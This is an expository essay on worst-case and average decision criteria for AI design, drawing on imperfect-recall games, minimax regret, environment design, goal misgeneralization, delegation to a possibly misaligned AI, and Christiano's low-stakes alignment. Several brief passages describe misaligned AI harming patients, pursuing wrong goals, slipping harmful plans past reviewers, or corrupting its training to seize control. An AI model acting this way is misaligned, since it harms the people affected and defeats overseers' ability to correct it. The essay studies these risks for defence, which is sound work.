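Software can be designed to forget in this way. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a driving assistant that can't store data about the driver because of privacy rules, and an AI agent that developers test in simulation and then release without memory of the test. Copies of one program that can't communicate are in the same position.

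A best plan can be hard to find for such an agent, so Tewolde and colleagues also study weaker requirements, which they call multiselves equilibria. Under these requirements, the agent considers changing its behaviour on one input while holding its behaviour on all others fixed, much as the agent normal form treats each type as a separate player.

Let $\pi_{x\to\alpha}$ be the policy that follows $\pi$ except on input $x$, where it chooses actions with the probabilities $\alpha$. In an EDT equilibrium, named after evidential decision theory,

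$$\bar U(\pi)\ge\bar U(\pi_{x\to\alpha})\quad\text{for every }x\text{ and }\alpha.$$

The change applies each time the input occurs. In a CDT equilibrium, named after causal decision theory, the agent considers changing its action on only one occasion. The condition is

$$\sum_a\big(\alpha(a)-\pi(a\mid x)\big)\frac{\partial\bar U}{\partial\pi(a\mid x)}\le0\quad\text{for every }x\text{ and }\alpha.$$

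Each derivative equals the expected number of times the input occurs, multiplied by the value, under generalized thirding, of taking action $a$ once. For the driver's best plan, the product is $\tfrac53\times\tfrac85=\tfrac83$ for both actions, so neither action is better.

Every best plan is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. Neither statement holds in reverse, as a small game from the 2023 paper shows. An agent gets 5 for choosing L, then R, then X; 1 for choosing R, then Y; and 0 for anything else, including C. It can't tell whether it is choosing between L, C and R for the first or the second time, but it recognises the later choice between X and Y.

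| Policy | Average payoff | EDT equilibrium | CDT equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| L or R with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |
| R, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| C, with X planned for later | 0 | No | Yes |

An agent that always chooses C gains nothing by switching to L or R once, because it needs both to get 5. It would gain by randomising between L and R every time, so always choosing C is not an EDT equilibrium. An agent that chooses R and then Y can improve only by changing its behaviour on two inputs together, and neither definition of equilibrium covers such joint changes.

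The loss from such miscoordination has no upper limit. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice. The reward is 1 for two lefts, 1,000 for two rights, and 0 for one of each. Going left twice passes both tests, since changing either choice alone would reduce the reward to 0.

If the same input never occurs twice in one run, the EDT and CDT equilibria are the same. With a single agent and a single input, every EDT equilibrium is a best plan. This applies to the driver, and because $4c-3c^2$ has only one peak, the driver's CDT equilibrium is also unique and optimal.

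As with rare types, whether a policy counts as an approximate equilibrium depends on when gains are measured. The 2023 paper measures them when the decision is made. The 2024 paper measures them in advance, arguing that this suits AI agents and teams better. Measuring in advance also avoids having to define beliefs at inputs that never occur.

### How hard it is to find them

The next table gives the difficulty of each problem when the tolerance for error may be exponentially small in the size of the game.

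| Solution | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan, or Nash equilibrium | Deciding whether a given average is attainable is NP-complete | Deciding whether one exists is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| EDT equilibrium | Finding one is PLS-complete if the number of actions per input has a fixed limit | Deciding whether one exists is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| CDT equilibrium | Finding one is CLS-complete | Finding one is PPAD-complete |

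No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and computer scientists believe that $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problems are even harder. PLS covers searches that improve a solution step by step until no local change helps. PPAD contains the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium in ordinary games, and CLS consists of the problems in both PLS and PPAD.

A single agent can find a CDT equilibrium in polynomial time if the tolerance is coarser and shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game. The same holds for an EDT equilibrium if the number of actions per input has a fixed limit. Approximating the best average payoff remains NP-hard even with a constant tolerance below one eighth of the payoff range.

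Checking whether a policy is a CDT equilibrium is also easier than checking whether it is an EDT equilibrium. For CDT, the gain from a one-off change is linear in $\alpha$, so checking each single action is enough. For EDT, the agent must maximise a polynomial over all mixtures. In the game above, no single action improves on C, but a mixture of L and R does.

With several agents, forgetting can leave a game without a Nash equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a penalty taker who chooses a side before the whistle, forgets it, and chooses again just before the kick. The shot can succeed only if both choices match. If the shooter reliably picks one side, the goalkeeper will cover it. But if both players randomise evenly, the shooter would do better to pick one side twice and avoid a mismatch. Such games may also have no EDT equilibrium, but they always have a CDT equilibrium.

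For a single agent, the CDT equilibria are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the average payoff, where no small change in the action probabilities yields a first-order gain. Gradient ascent repeatedly makes small changes in the direction that raises the average fastest, so it can find these equilibria when the agent can adjust the probabilities on each input separately. It may also stop at a policy as poor as always choosing C.

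Tewolde and colleagues ask whether causal reasoning is more suitable for agents with limited computing power because it requires less computation. This advantage applies to finding a CDT equilibrium, whatever its average payoff. Deciding whether any CDT equilibrium reaches a given average payoff is NP-hard, like the corresponding question about the best plan.

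## Worst-case scores and the scores between worst case and average

A designer who doesn't know the input distribution can't compute an average, but can still use the worst-case criterion. Wald's rule selects the policy whose largest loss is smallest. Statisticians call it minimax loss, and it amounts to maximising $W(\pi)$. In 1951 Leonard Savage, a critic of this rule, applied the same idea to regret, which gives the rule of minimax regret. The two rules solve

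$$\min_\pi\max_x\big(-U(\pi,x)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_\pi\max_x r(\pi,x).$$

### Two rules for the assistant

Take the assistant that must treat all requests alike, and let it answer with probability $q$ and refer otherwise.

| Kind | Payoff | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | $q$ | $1-q$ |
| B | $0.5+0.5q$ | $0.5(1-q)$ |
| C | $-20q$ | $20q$ |

Under minimax loss, only C matters. C's payoff is below zero for any positive $q$, so the assistant always refers. The assistant's worst payoff is then 0, and its average payoff is 0.045.

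Under minimax regret, the best $q$ makes the larger of $1-q$ and $20q$ as small as possible. That happens when the two are equal, at $q=1/21$, where both are $20/21$, or about 0.95. The assistant then answers one request in 21 and averages $0.045+0.745/21$, or about 0.08, compared with 0.79 if it always answers.

Economists have long complained that minimax loss is extremely cautious. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) considers a policy maker who can keep the status quo or adopt a new policy whose effect the data can't fully determine. It proves that a policy maker who uses minimax loss keeps the status quo whatever the data show, much as the assistant refers everything.

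When neither option is better in every case, minimax regret typically mixes the two. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes a choice between two treatments when some outcomes are missing from the data. If one treatment is better whatever the missing outcomes were, the minimax-regret rule gives it to everyone. Otherwise, the rule randomly assigns some patients to each treatment. If answering gains the assistant at most $g$ over referring on some inputs and loses at most $h$ on others, it should answer with probability $g/(g+h)$. Here $g=1$ and $h=20$, so the probability is $1/21$.

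The low average comes from having to treat every request alike. If the assistant can choose separately for each kind of request, minimax regret selects the same policy as the average criterion. Something similar can hold when the designer has to learn the payoffs from data. According to *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021), a planner may be able to apply minimax regret separately to each group of people with the same characteristics if the policy is unrestricted and the results for one group carry no information about another.

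Regret also has a drawback, since it depends on options the policy never uses. Suppose the assistant gets a third option with payoffs of 10 on A, 1 on B and −1,000 on C. The minimax-regret policy never uses it, but the best possible payoff on A rises from 1 to 10, so the regret on A becomes $10-q$. This equals $20q$ at $q=10/21$. The assistant now answers almost half of all requests instead of one in 21, even though the payoffs for answering and referring haven't changed. Under minimax loss, it still refers every request.

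### The least favourable distribution

A worst-case policy is also the best average policy for some input distribution. To see why, imagine an adversary who picks the distribution after seeing the policy. The adversary can do no better than put all the probability on the input with the highest regret, because an average never exceeds its largest term. The largest regret on any input therefore equals the largest average regret under any distribution $p$. With finitely many inputs and actions, and policies that may randomise, the minimax theorem allows us to reverse the order of the two choices:

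$$\min_\pi\max_p\sum_x p(x)\,r(\pi,x)=\max_p\min_\pi\sum_x p(x)\,r(\pi,x).$$

The distribution that solves the right side is called the least favourable distribution. The minimax-regret policy has the lowest average regret under this distribution, and so the highest average payoff.

For the assistant, the least favourable distribution gives A probability $20/21$ and C probability $1/21$. Answering then averages $20/21-20/21=0$, and referring also averages 0. Every $q$ has an average regret of $20/21$, which is the minimax regret. The policy with $q=1/21$ is therefore average-optimal, but so is "always answer", which has a regret of 20 on C. Being optimal for the least favourable distribution is necessary but not sufficient for a policy to be minimax. For minimax loss, a distribution of only C requests is least favourable, and referring is the best policy there.

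The assistant's designer can therefore question a worst-case rule by asking whether anything like the least favourable distribution, in which C makes up nearly 5% of requests and B never occurs, could happen. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, prove a version of the theorem for planners who consider several distributions possible. They add that the worst-case plan is often the best one under a "maximum entropy" prior, a prior that people don't usually regard as overly pessimistic.

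### What the worst case ignores

Suppose the assistant also receives another kind of request, D, which it can recognise and treat separately. Answering a D request is worth 0.9 and referring it is worth 0, so referring every D request has a regret of 0.9. The largest regret on the other kinds is at least 0.95 under any policy. Minimax regret therefore scores answering all D requests and answering none of them equally, even if D makes up 99% of requests. Minimax loss also scores them equally, because the worst payoff is 0 either way.

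This problem arises when researchers use a worst-case rule to train agents in simulation. In unsupervised environment design, an adversary searches for simulated environments, called levels, where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which extends the method to choosing an agent's opponents, aims to limit worst-case regret rather than raise average performance. Choosing levels by high regret works better than choosing them by low reward, because an adversary that looks for low reward tends to pick impossible levels, where the agent can't learn anything. An impossible level has no regret, since no policy would do better.

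In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show how the training can stall. In their example, two T-shaped mazes look the same to the agent but require it to turn in different directions. In these mazes the agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing. It can only guess, so it averages 0 and has a regret of 1. In ordinary mazes it gets 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so its regret is never above 0.9. The adversary ends up choosing each T-maze half the time and never an ordinary maze, although the agent could still learn to solve the ordinary ones.

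Their remedy, "Bayesian level-perfect" minimax regret, solves a series of games. The first is the usual game between agent and adversary. In the second, the adversary must choose from the levels it didn't use in the first. The agent must keep its behaviour in every situation that could arise on the levels already used, but can change it anywhere else. The games continue until the adversary has used every level. Each new game leaves the regret on earlier levels unchanged and never raises the highest regret on the remaining ones. For the assistant, the first game fixes a probability of $1/21$ for A, B and C, and the later ones make it answer every D request.

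In one experiment, an agent scored 1 for pulling the correct one of 64 levers and −1 for pulling any other. The agent could see which lever was correct unless an adversary hid the answer, which made both scores ten times as large. A random guess has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while regret is at most 2 when it is visible. Standard regret-based training almost always hid the answer, and the resulting agent failed even when it could see it. The agent trained with a refined method, ReMiDi, always pulled the correct lever when the answer was visible. When the answer was hidden, both agents were right about one time in 64, so both satisfied minimax regret despite their different results with visible answers.

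The next experiment trained simulated robots to walk. The adversary could disturb their movements or choose levels that required an arbitrary action the robots had no way to know. The table gives the mean reward for walking without disturbances.

| Training method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Lowest reward | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
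| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to contain regret that no agent can remove. They acknowledge that such regret hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could do well on every level. Their method also requires knowing which situations can arise on which levels. They could compute this exactly in their experiments, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere.

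### Regret and misgeneralised goals

Minimax regret has a strong advantage over the average where an agent can do well on every level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that remain capable in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. In one of its environments, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so a mouse that runs to that corner does almost as well as one that looks for cheese. After training, the cheese may be anywhere.

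Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguishes the two goals. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training stops once the average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it may therefore stop at such a policy, but the theorem does not determine which of the nearly optimal policies training will find.

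The corresponding theorem for minimax regret rules out this failure. The agent in this model can see which level it is on, so some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and its average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under every distribution of levels. If the agent can't see everything relevant, the bound on regret rises by the amount that no policy can avoid. In the T-maze example that amount is 1, so an agent that never solves an ordinary maze could still satisfy the guarantee.

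The experiments used three grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents pursued the wrong goal in two of the environments until the share reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, a 1% share was enough to prevent this. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% in the corner maze, and some succeeded at lower shares. The most advanced method, which also creates new levels by editing high-regret ones, worked in all three environments at every positive share tested when the researchers gave it the exact regret.

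Developers usually have to estimate regret because they don't know the best possible result on a level. In place of that result, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the highest reward an agent had ever obtained on the level. This worked badly in an environment with keys and chests, where the distinguishing levels had few chests and the agent rarely got a high reward by chance. The estimated regret on those levels was therefore misleadingly small, and the advanced method did worse than ordinary training. The theorem also assumes that the adversary can reach the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct on them. When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, regret-based training helped only if the edits could create some.

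Minimax loss doesn't offer the same protection. If a maze has no path to the cheese, every policy gets a reward of zero there, so a policy that ignores cheese in every other maze can tie for the best worst-case score.

### Averaging over the worst cases

Several scores lie between the average and the worst case. One is the mean payoff over the worst share $\alpha$ of inputs, counted by probability. Researchers call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For "always answer", the worst 10% of requests consists of the 1% that are C and another 9% that pay 1. The score is

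$$\frac{0.01\times(-20)+0.09\times1}{0.10}=-1.1.$$

| Worst share of requests | Always answer | Always refer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −20 | 0 |
| 5% | −3.2 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.1 | 0 |
| 21% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.79 | 0.045 |

Always referring scores better when $\alpha$ is below 21%, and always answering scores better when it is above 21%. Mixing the two policies in any proportion doesn't help. The score still depends on the input distribution, but it gives rare disasters much more weight than the average does.

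*No Regrets* (2024) used this score to compare ways of training agents to navigate in a simulation. All the methods had similar success rates across all levels. On the hardest levels, agents trained on levels from which they could still learn did better than most others over a wide range of $\alpha$. The only method that did as well used a measure close to the true regret and drew only solvable levels. The same measure did poorly when the draw included unsolvable levels, because it gave them priority. *No Regrets* concludes that existing regret-based methods perform weakly because they estimate regret poorly.

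A designer can also divide the inputs into groups and require a good average in each. Suppose 4% of requests concern medicines, made up of all the C requests (1%) and some A requests (3%). "Always answer" then averages $(0.03-0.20)/0.04=-4.25$ on medicines and 1 on everything else. The group score reveals the problem only because the groups happen to separate the dangerous requests from most of the others. If we divided requests by the user's age instead, and every age group had 1% C requests and the usual mix of A and B, each group would average 0.79.

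The third kind of score is the worst average over a set of possible input distributions. With B still at 9%, "always answer" averages $1-21c$ when C's share is $c$, so its worst average comes from the largest share that the designer considers possible. If that share is 3%, the worst average is 0.37 and answering is still better than referring, but if it is 10%, the worst average is −1.1 and referring is better.

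The mean over the worst 10% was also −1.1, because it equals the worst average over all distributions that make each input at most ten times as likely. Such a distribution can raise C's probability from 1% to 10%. Similarly, the lowest group average is the worst average over all mixtures of the groups, if the distribution within each group stays the same. A larger set of distributions makes the score more cautious. A set with one distribution gives the ordinary average, and the set of all distributions gives the worst case over inputs.

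The same method can deal with uncertainty about payoffs. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) applied it to a scoring rule that helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide whether to release people before trial, using data from 1,891 cases. The rule always gives the same score to people with the same record, so nobody could observe what would have happened to them with a different score. Because many models of the outcomes fit such data equally well, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the rule that does best under the least favourable of these models. The existing rule is a safe fallback because its results are known.

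According to the method, the scoring rule could safely classify more people as low-risk if the calculation gave new violent crimes a low enough weight. When the weight was high, the method kept the existing rule. It also kept the existing recommendations on cash bail, because the data were too noisy to establish an improvement. Unlike the planner who keeps the status quo whatever the data show, this method can recommend a change when the data and the assumptions about outcomes are strong enough.

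### Why a worst-case plan may not survive the input

With a single prior, the best plan prescribes the best action on each input. With a set of priors, it may not, even if the policy can choose freely on each input and nobody reacts to it. Grünwald and Halpern give an example, retold here as a diagnosis. Two thirds of the patients with a certain complaint have a disease. A doctor is about to get the result of a new test, but nobody knows how the result relates to the disease. A wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1. The set of priors contains every joint distribution of results and disease in which two thirds of the patients have the disease.

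Before the test result arrives, the plan with the lowest worst-case error rate is to diagnose the disease in every patient. This plan is wrong one third of the time under every prior in the set. No plan can guarantee a lower rate, because the test might be pure noise.

Then the result comes back positive. Among patients with a positive result, the share with the disease could be anything from 0 to 1, so either diagnosis could be wrong every time. Under the worst-case rule, the doctor should now toss a coin, which limits the expected loss to 1/2. The same is true after a negative result, and the doctor knows all this in advance.

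Tossing a coin is a poor policy here because, under every prior in the set, its expected loss is 1/2 and the original plan's is 1/3. The two calculations differ because each result has its own worst prior. After a positive result, the doctor fears that everyone with a positive result is healthy, and after a negative result, that everyone with a negative result is healthy. If both were true, nobody would have the disease, which contradicts what the doctor knows.

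Grünwald and Halpern trace the conflict to a difference between two games against a bookie. In the first, the bookie chooses a prior before anyone sees the result, and the original plan is optimal throughout. In the second, the bookie sees the result before choosing, and the coin toss is optimal throughout. Each game's rule is consistent, and the conflict arises only when a planner switches from one game to the other. In the doctor's case, the relation between the test and the disease doesn't change when a result arrives, so the first game describes it better.

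The conflict disappears if the set of priors is "rectangular", meaning that it contains every combination of a possible distribution of results with possible rates of disease after each result. Any action that is minimax after the result is then also part of a minimax plan, and the converse holds if every prior gives each result a positive probability. But to make the set rectangular, the doctor would have to enlarge it to include every joint distribution, even the one in which nobody is ill. This would discard the one thing known about the disease, so the doctor would toss a coin from the start.

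### Delegating to an AI whose goals are unknown

A designer can also score a policy by a weighted mean of its worst and best cases, called the Hurwicz criterion in economics, instead of choosing a set of distributions. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) uses this criterion to study the delegation of medical treatment to an AI that may either maximise the designer's payoff (aligned) or minimise it (misaligned). The payoff from treating a patient is 1 if the treatment works and −1 if it doesn't, and the payoff from not treating is 0. The designer knows only the share $p$ of patients in each group for whom the treatment works.

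The designer can limit the AI in two ways. One is to fix the share $r$ of the group that will receive treatment, so that the AI chooses only which patients are treated. The other is to restrict the information the AI receives about each patient, so that the probability of success given that information always stays between a lower limit $\tau$ and an upper limit. The worst case combines a misaligned AI with the most harmful relation between the information and the outcomes that these limits allow, and the best case combines an aligned AI with the most helpful relation.

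Take a group with $p=4/9$. If the information is unrestricted and the AI treats 4/9 of the patients, an aligned AI can select exactly those who benefit, for a payoff of 4/9. A misaligned AI can select only patients who don't benefit, for a payoff of −4/9. With a weight of $\eta=5/8$ on the worst case, the score is −1/9, and the designer would do better to treat nobody. (Without a fixed share, a misaligned AI could do even more damage by treating all 5/9 of the patients who don't benefit.)

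Now suppose the probability of success can't fall below 1/3 for any patient, and the AI treats one sixth of the group. An aligned AI can still find patients who are certain to benefit, so the best case is 1/6. In the worst case, a third of the treated patients benefit and two thirds don't, for a payoff of $\tfrac16\times(\tfrac13-\tfrac23)=-\tfrac1{18}$. The score is

$$\tfrac58\times\left(-\tfrac1{18}\right)+\tfrac38\times\tfrac16=\tfrac1{36},$$

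so delegating is now better than treating nobody.

Fudenberg and Liang call the set of best available pairs of worst-case and best-case payoffs the risk-reward frontier. With unrestricted information, it is a straight line with a slope of −1, so changing the share of patients treated can only trade a gain in the best case for an equal loss in the worst case. The designer should therefore delegate fully if $\eta$ is below 1/2 and not at all if it is above. Restricting the information improves this trade-off. In the example, the best-case payoff rises by 1/6 while the worst-case payoff falls by only 1/18.

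We can derive the best lower limit for groups with $p$ below 1/2. The upper limit should be 1, and the AI should treat the largest share of patients who could all be certain to benefit, which is $r=(p-\tau)/(1-\tau)$. The best case is then $r$ and the worst case is $-r(1-2\tau)$, so the score is

$$\frac{p-\tau}{1-\tau}\,\big(1-2\eta(1-\tau)\big).$$

If the best $\tau$ lies between 0 and $p$, it satisfies $1-\tau=\sqrt{(1-p)/(2\eta)}$. For $p=4/9$ and $\eta=5/8$, this gives $\tau=1/3$, the limit used above. When $\eta=1/(2(1-p))$, the solution reaches $\tau=p$ and the information no longer distinguishes between patients. At higher weights, the designer should not rely on the AI. For groups with $p$ above 1/2, the same argument applies with $p$ and $1-p$ exchanged, because the default there is to treat everyone and the AI is used to find the exceptions.

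| Age group | Share for whom treatment works | Weight on the worst case at which reliance ends |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.56 |

The age groups and success rates come from Fudenberg and Liang, and the weights follow from the formula. As the designer becomes more cautious, the AI loses its role first in the groups where the right decision is most predictable, and keeps it longest where the success rate is close to 1/2.

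The best restrictions on the AI's information are asymmetric. If a treatment is unlikely to help, the AI may receive information that identifies patients who will certainly benefit, but little that identifies patients the treatment would harm, because a misaligned AI could use that information to choose its victims. If the treatment is likely to help most patients, the restrictions are reversed.

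In the model, the AI is either completely aligned or completely misaligned, and the designer decides once, without learning from the results. The designer can also set the limits on information freely, whereas a hospital would have to establish that no combination of scans, notes and test results could identify patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how to derive such limits from real data.

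Both payoffs on the frontier are also averages over a group of patients. In the worst case of the example, the loss of 1/18 falls entirely on the one-sixth of the group who are treated, and each of them loses 1/3 in expectation. To ensure that no patient can expect to lose from treatment, the designer would need a lower limit of at least 1/2. The lower limit can't exceed the group's success rate of 4/9, so the only policy that meets this requirement is to treat nobody.

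## When an average is enough and when single inputs matter

Critics reject worst-case rules because they lead to results such as treating nobody or referring every request. They argue that expected utility already accounts for a rare disaster by multiplying its loss by its probability. If a precaution costs $c$ and prevents a loss $D$ that has probability $p$, the average favours the precaution whenever $pD>c$. By this rule, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million justifies spending up to 10, whereas a worst-case score would justify spending almost 10 million.

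John Harsanyi made this case against the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people choosing the principles of their society would use the maximin rule, another name for the worst-case criterion. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (2014, first published in 1975), Harsanyi argues that the rule leads to absurd decisions. In his example, a New Yorker can take a tedious, badly paid job at home or a much better one in Chicago, but has to fly there. Because the plane might crash, maximin favours the tedious job however safe flying is, unless we also count the chance of a fatal accident in New York.

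*Maximin*, an article on regulation, likewise argues that following the maximin rule would generally reduce well-being. It allows exceptions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, but an ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also recommend eliminating those cases.

Critics of judging a policy by its average mainly reply that the probabilities of rare inputs are poorly known, that the inputs in use may differ from those tested, that someone may choose the inputs, and that one failure may be irreversible.

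### Poorly known probabilities and changing inputs

A designer who is unsure of a probability can still use the average. Suppose a designer is 90% confident that dangerous requests arrive one time in a million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that they arrive one time in a thousand. The expected share is $0.9\times10^{-6}+0.1\times10^{-3}$, or about one in 10,000. For a fixed policy, the average payoff is linear in this share, so the designer can use the expected value. That value is about a hundred times the more likely estimate, so the average already gives dangerous requests more weight because of the doubt.

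Averages are harder to use when some losses are rare and enormous. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety research has to bound the worst outcomes because the average is uninformative when the distribution of losses has a long tail. Suppose a loss of 10 has probability 1/10, a loss of 100 has probability 1/100, and so on up to a loss of a million. Each of the six possible losses adds 1 to the expected loss, which is 6. But a test on 1,000 inputs has only about a 10% chance of including any of the three largest, so it usually misses half of the expected loss. The problem here is the estimate, and the average would still work as a criterion if the designer knew the probabilities of the largest losses. If the pattern continued forever, however, the expected loss would be infinite, and the average could no longer rank policies that shared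 this tail.

Navaie compares AI safety with commercial aviation, which aims to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight-hours. The figure is only an analogy, since AI safety lacks the accident data and stable conditions that would make such a number meaningful. The aviation target is a strict limit on how often disasters may happen, not a worst-case score. Over 100 million flight-hours, it would allow an expected 0.1 disasters. Maximizing expected utility would lead to a similar limit if a crash were assigned a low enough utility.

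An average over inputs is hard to defend when nobody can justify even rough probabilities for them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* gives artificial intelligence as a possible example. The paper acknowledges the appeal of maximin, which chooses the option with the best worst case, but warns that eliminating the worst case may impose high costs, remove large benefits or create new risks of unknown probability. The designer can instead judge a policy by its worst average over a set of plausible distributions.

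If the distribution of inputs changes after release, the test score becomes an unreliable estimate because it weights inputs by their old frequencies. The right score is the average over the new distribution, which the designer may not know in advance. Even someone who judges policies by their average therefore has a reason to care about single inputs, since a policy with no regret on any input is optimal under every distribution.

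### When someone chooses the inputs

Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of users search for the input on which a policy does worst, and find it. The policy's expected payoff is then

$$(1-\alpha)\,\bar U(\pi)+\alpha\,W(\pi).$$

Suppose an assistant incurs a loss of 20 on one request in a million. If attackers make up 1% of users and send only requests like that one, the average loss from these failures rises 10,000-fold, to about 0.20 per request, although the policy hasn't changed.

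This is still an expected payoff, but the input distribution now depends on the policy. If the developer fixes one failure, the attackers move to the next worst. An average over a fixed set of test inputs can't reflect this change, so the reply does count against the usual form of the average criterion. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, maximizing expected utility approaches applying the worst-case criterion to the inputs that attackers can find.

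*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research organisation FAR.AI, observes that even systems with superhuman skill in a narrow domain are highly vulnerable to attack. It suggests that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average performance as systems improve. If so, a rising benchmark score would be weak evidence that a system can withstand attackers.

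### One failure in a million uses

If each use of a system fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ uses is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of one in a million:

| Independent uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general formula, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, in which each query $i$ has its own probability $p_i$ of producing the harmful behaviour. They point out that developers typically test on hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models answer billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million would produce about 1,000 failures daily. Keeping the chance of any failure in a day below 1% would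 require a rate of about one in 100 billion.

If a policy fails on one use in a million on average and each failure causes a loss of $D$, the expected loss over a million uses is $D$, which is a million times the average loss per use. The average therefore gives the expected total loss, even though the chance of at least one failure is 63%. That chance matters more than the expected number of failures when a single failure is irreversible.

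Suppose each successful use is worth 1, and the first failure prevents all later uses. Out of a million planned uses, the expected number of successful ones is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}(1-p)^t\approx\frac{1-e^{-np}}{p}\approx632{,}000.$$

The failures therefore destroy 37% of the possible value, whereas a test that treats each use separately would show a loss of only 0.0001%. With 10 million planned uses, the expected number of successes is still only about a million, so failures destroy 90% of the value. Calculating expected utility over the whole sequence of uses accounts for this loss. Averaging over single inputs misses it because it ignores the effect of an earlier failure on later uses.

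### Low stakes and high stakes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that good average performance on the training distribution is not enough for powerful systems, because their failures could quickly cause irreversible damage. Even if such a system fails on new kinds of input, or with small probability on familiar ones, it must never fail too badly. This requirement limits the loss on each input but does not demand the best action every time. Christiano wants a model that never produces an output a capable overseer would consider catastrophic.

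He doubts that searching for failures can guarantee this. If finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds, the 30th takes 34 years. One reader added that even if a search found every failure, developers might be unable to show that it had.

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes a setting where the average is enough. Stakes are low if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. AI systems must therefore be unable to corrupt their training or seize control before retraining corrects them. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) call a setting high-stakes if a catastrophe is possible, which makes it important to avoid the worst failures. They propose generating examples that make a model fail and training it on them.

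Christiano also gives a formal version. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the AI gives output $y$ at step $t$ and behaves as intended from then on. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that one output can make to this utility, and let $k$ be the number of steps before new data can influence the AI's decisions. Over $T$ decisions, the goal is to lose no more than order $\rho k\sqrt T$ in total, compared with an AI that always behaves as intended.

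If $y_t$ is the actual output and $y_t^*$ the intended one, then $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)=U_t(y_t)$, because both sides describe the same history followed by good behaviour. The total loss is therefore

$$\sum_t\big[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\big],$$

a sum with one term per decision. Retraining can keep this sum low even if the inputs change, because the AI learns from the new inputs before the losses add up to much. Ignoring constants, with $\rho=1$, $k=100$ and 100 million decisions, the bound is 1 million, or 0.01 per decision. If one decision could cost a million, the bound would be 10,000 per decision, which is useless.

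Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for convex losses, but neural networks don't have convex losses, and Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect something similar for them. The argument also assumes that the training signal is correct for each decision. He warns that if humans can't understand what the AI is doing, the world could deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of them catastrophic in itself. A commenter wondered whether assuming low stakes would favour training methods that raise the stakes in practice.

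### Reasons for assuming the worst

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, separates several often-confused reasons for assuming the worst. One is that an opponent may be looking for weaknesses. If an AI wants to get a harmful plan past human reviewers, it doesn't help that few plans are harmful, because the AI will look for those few.

Training is different because it isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model. If half of the models it might produce were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be 50%. How common dangerous models are matters much more than whether any exist, so the post uses the average here.

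Researchers may also assume the worst to find a solution that works everywhere. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, since a method that is secure in that case is also secure when nobody is listening. Another reason to assume the worst is that extra effort does the most good when success and failure are about equally likely. If the chance of success $P$ follows a logistic curve as research progresses, the gain from a little more progress is proportional to $P(1-P)$. This product is 0.25 when $P$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $P$ is 1% or 99%, so a researcher who thinks success is very likely should prepare for worse conditions than they expect.

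Unlikely failures can add up. With 100 independent ways to fail, each with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. People also tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

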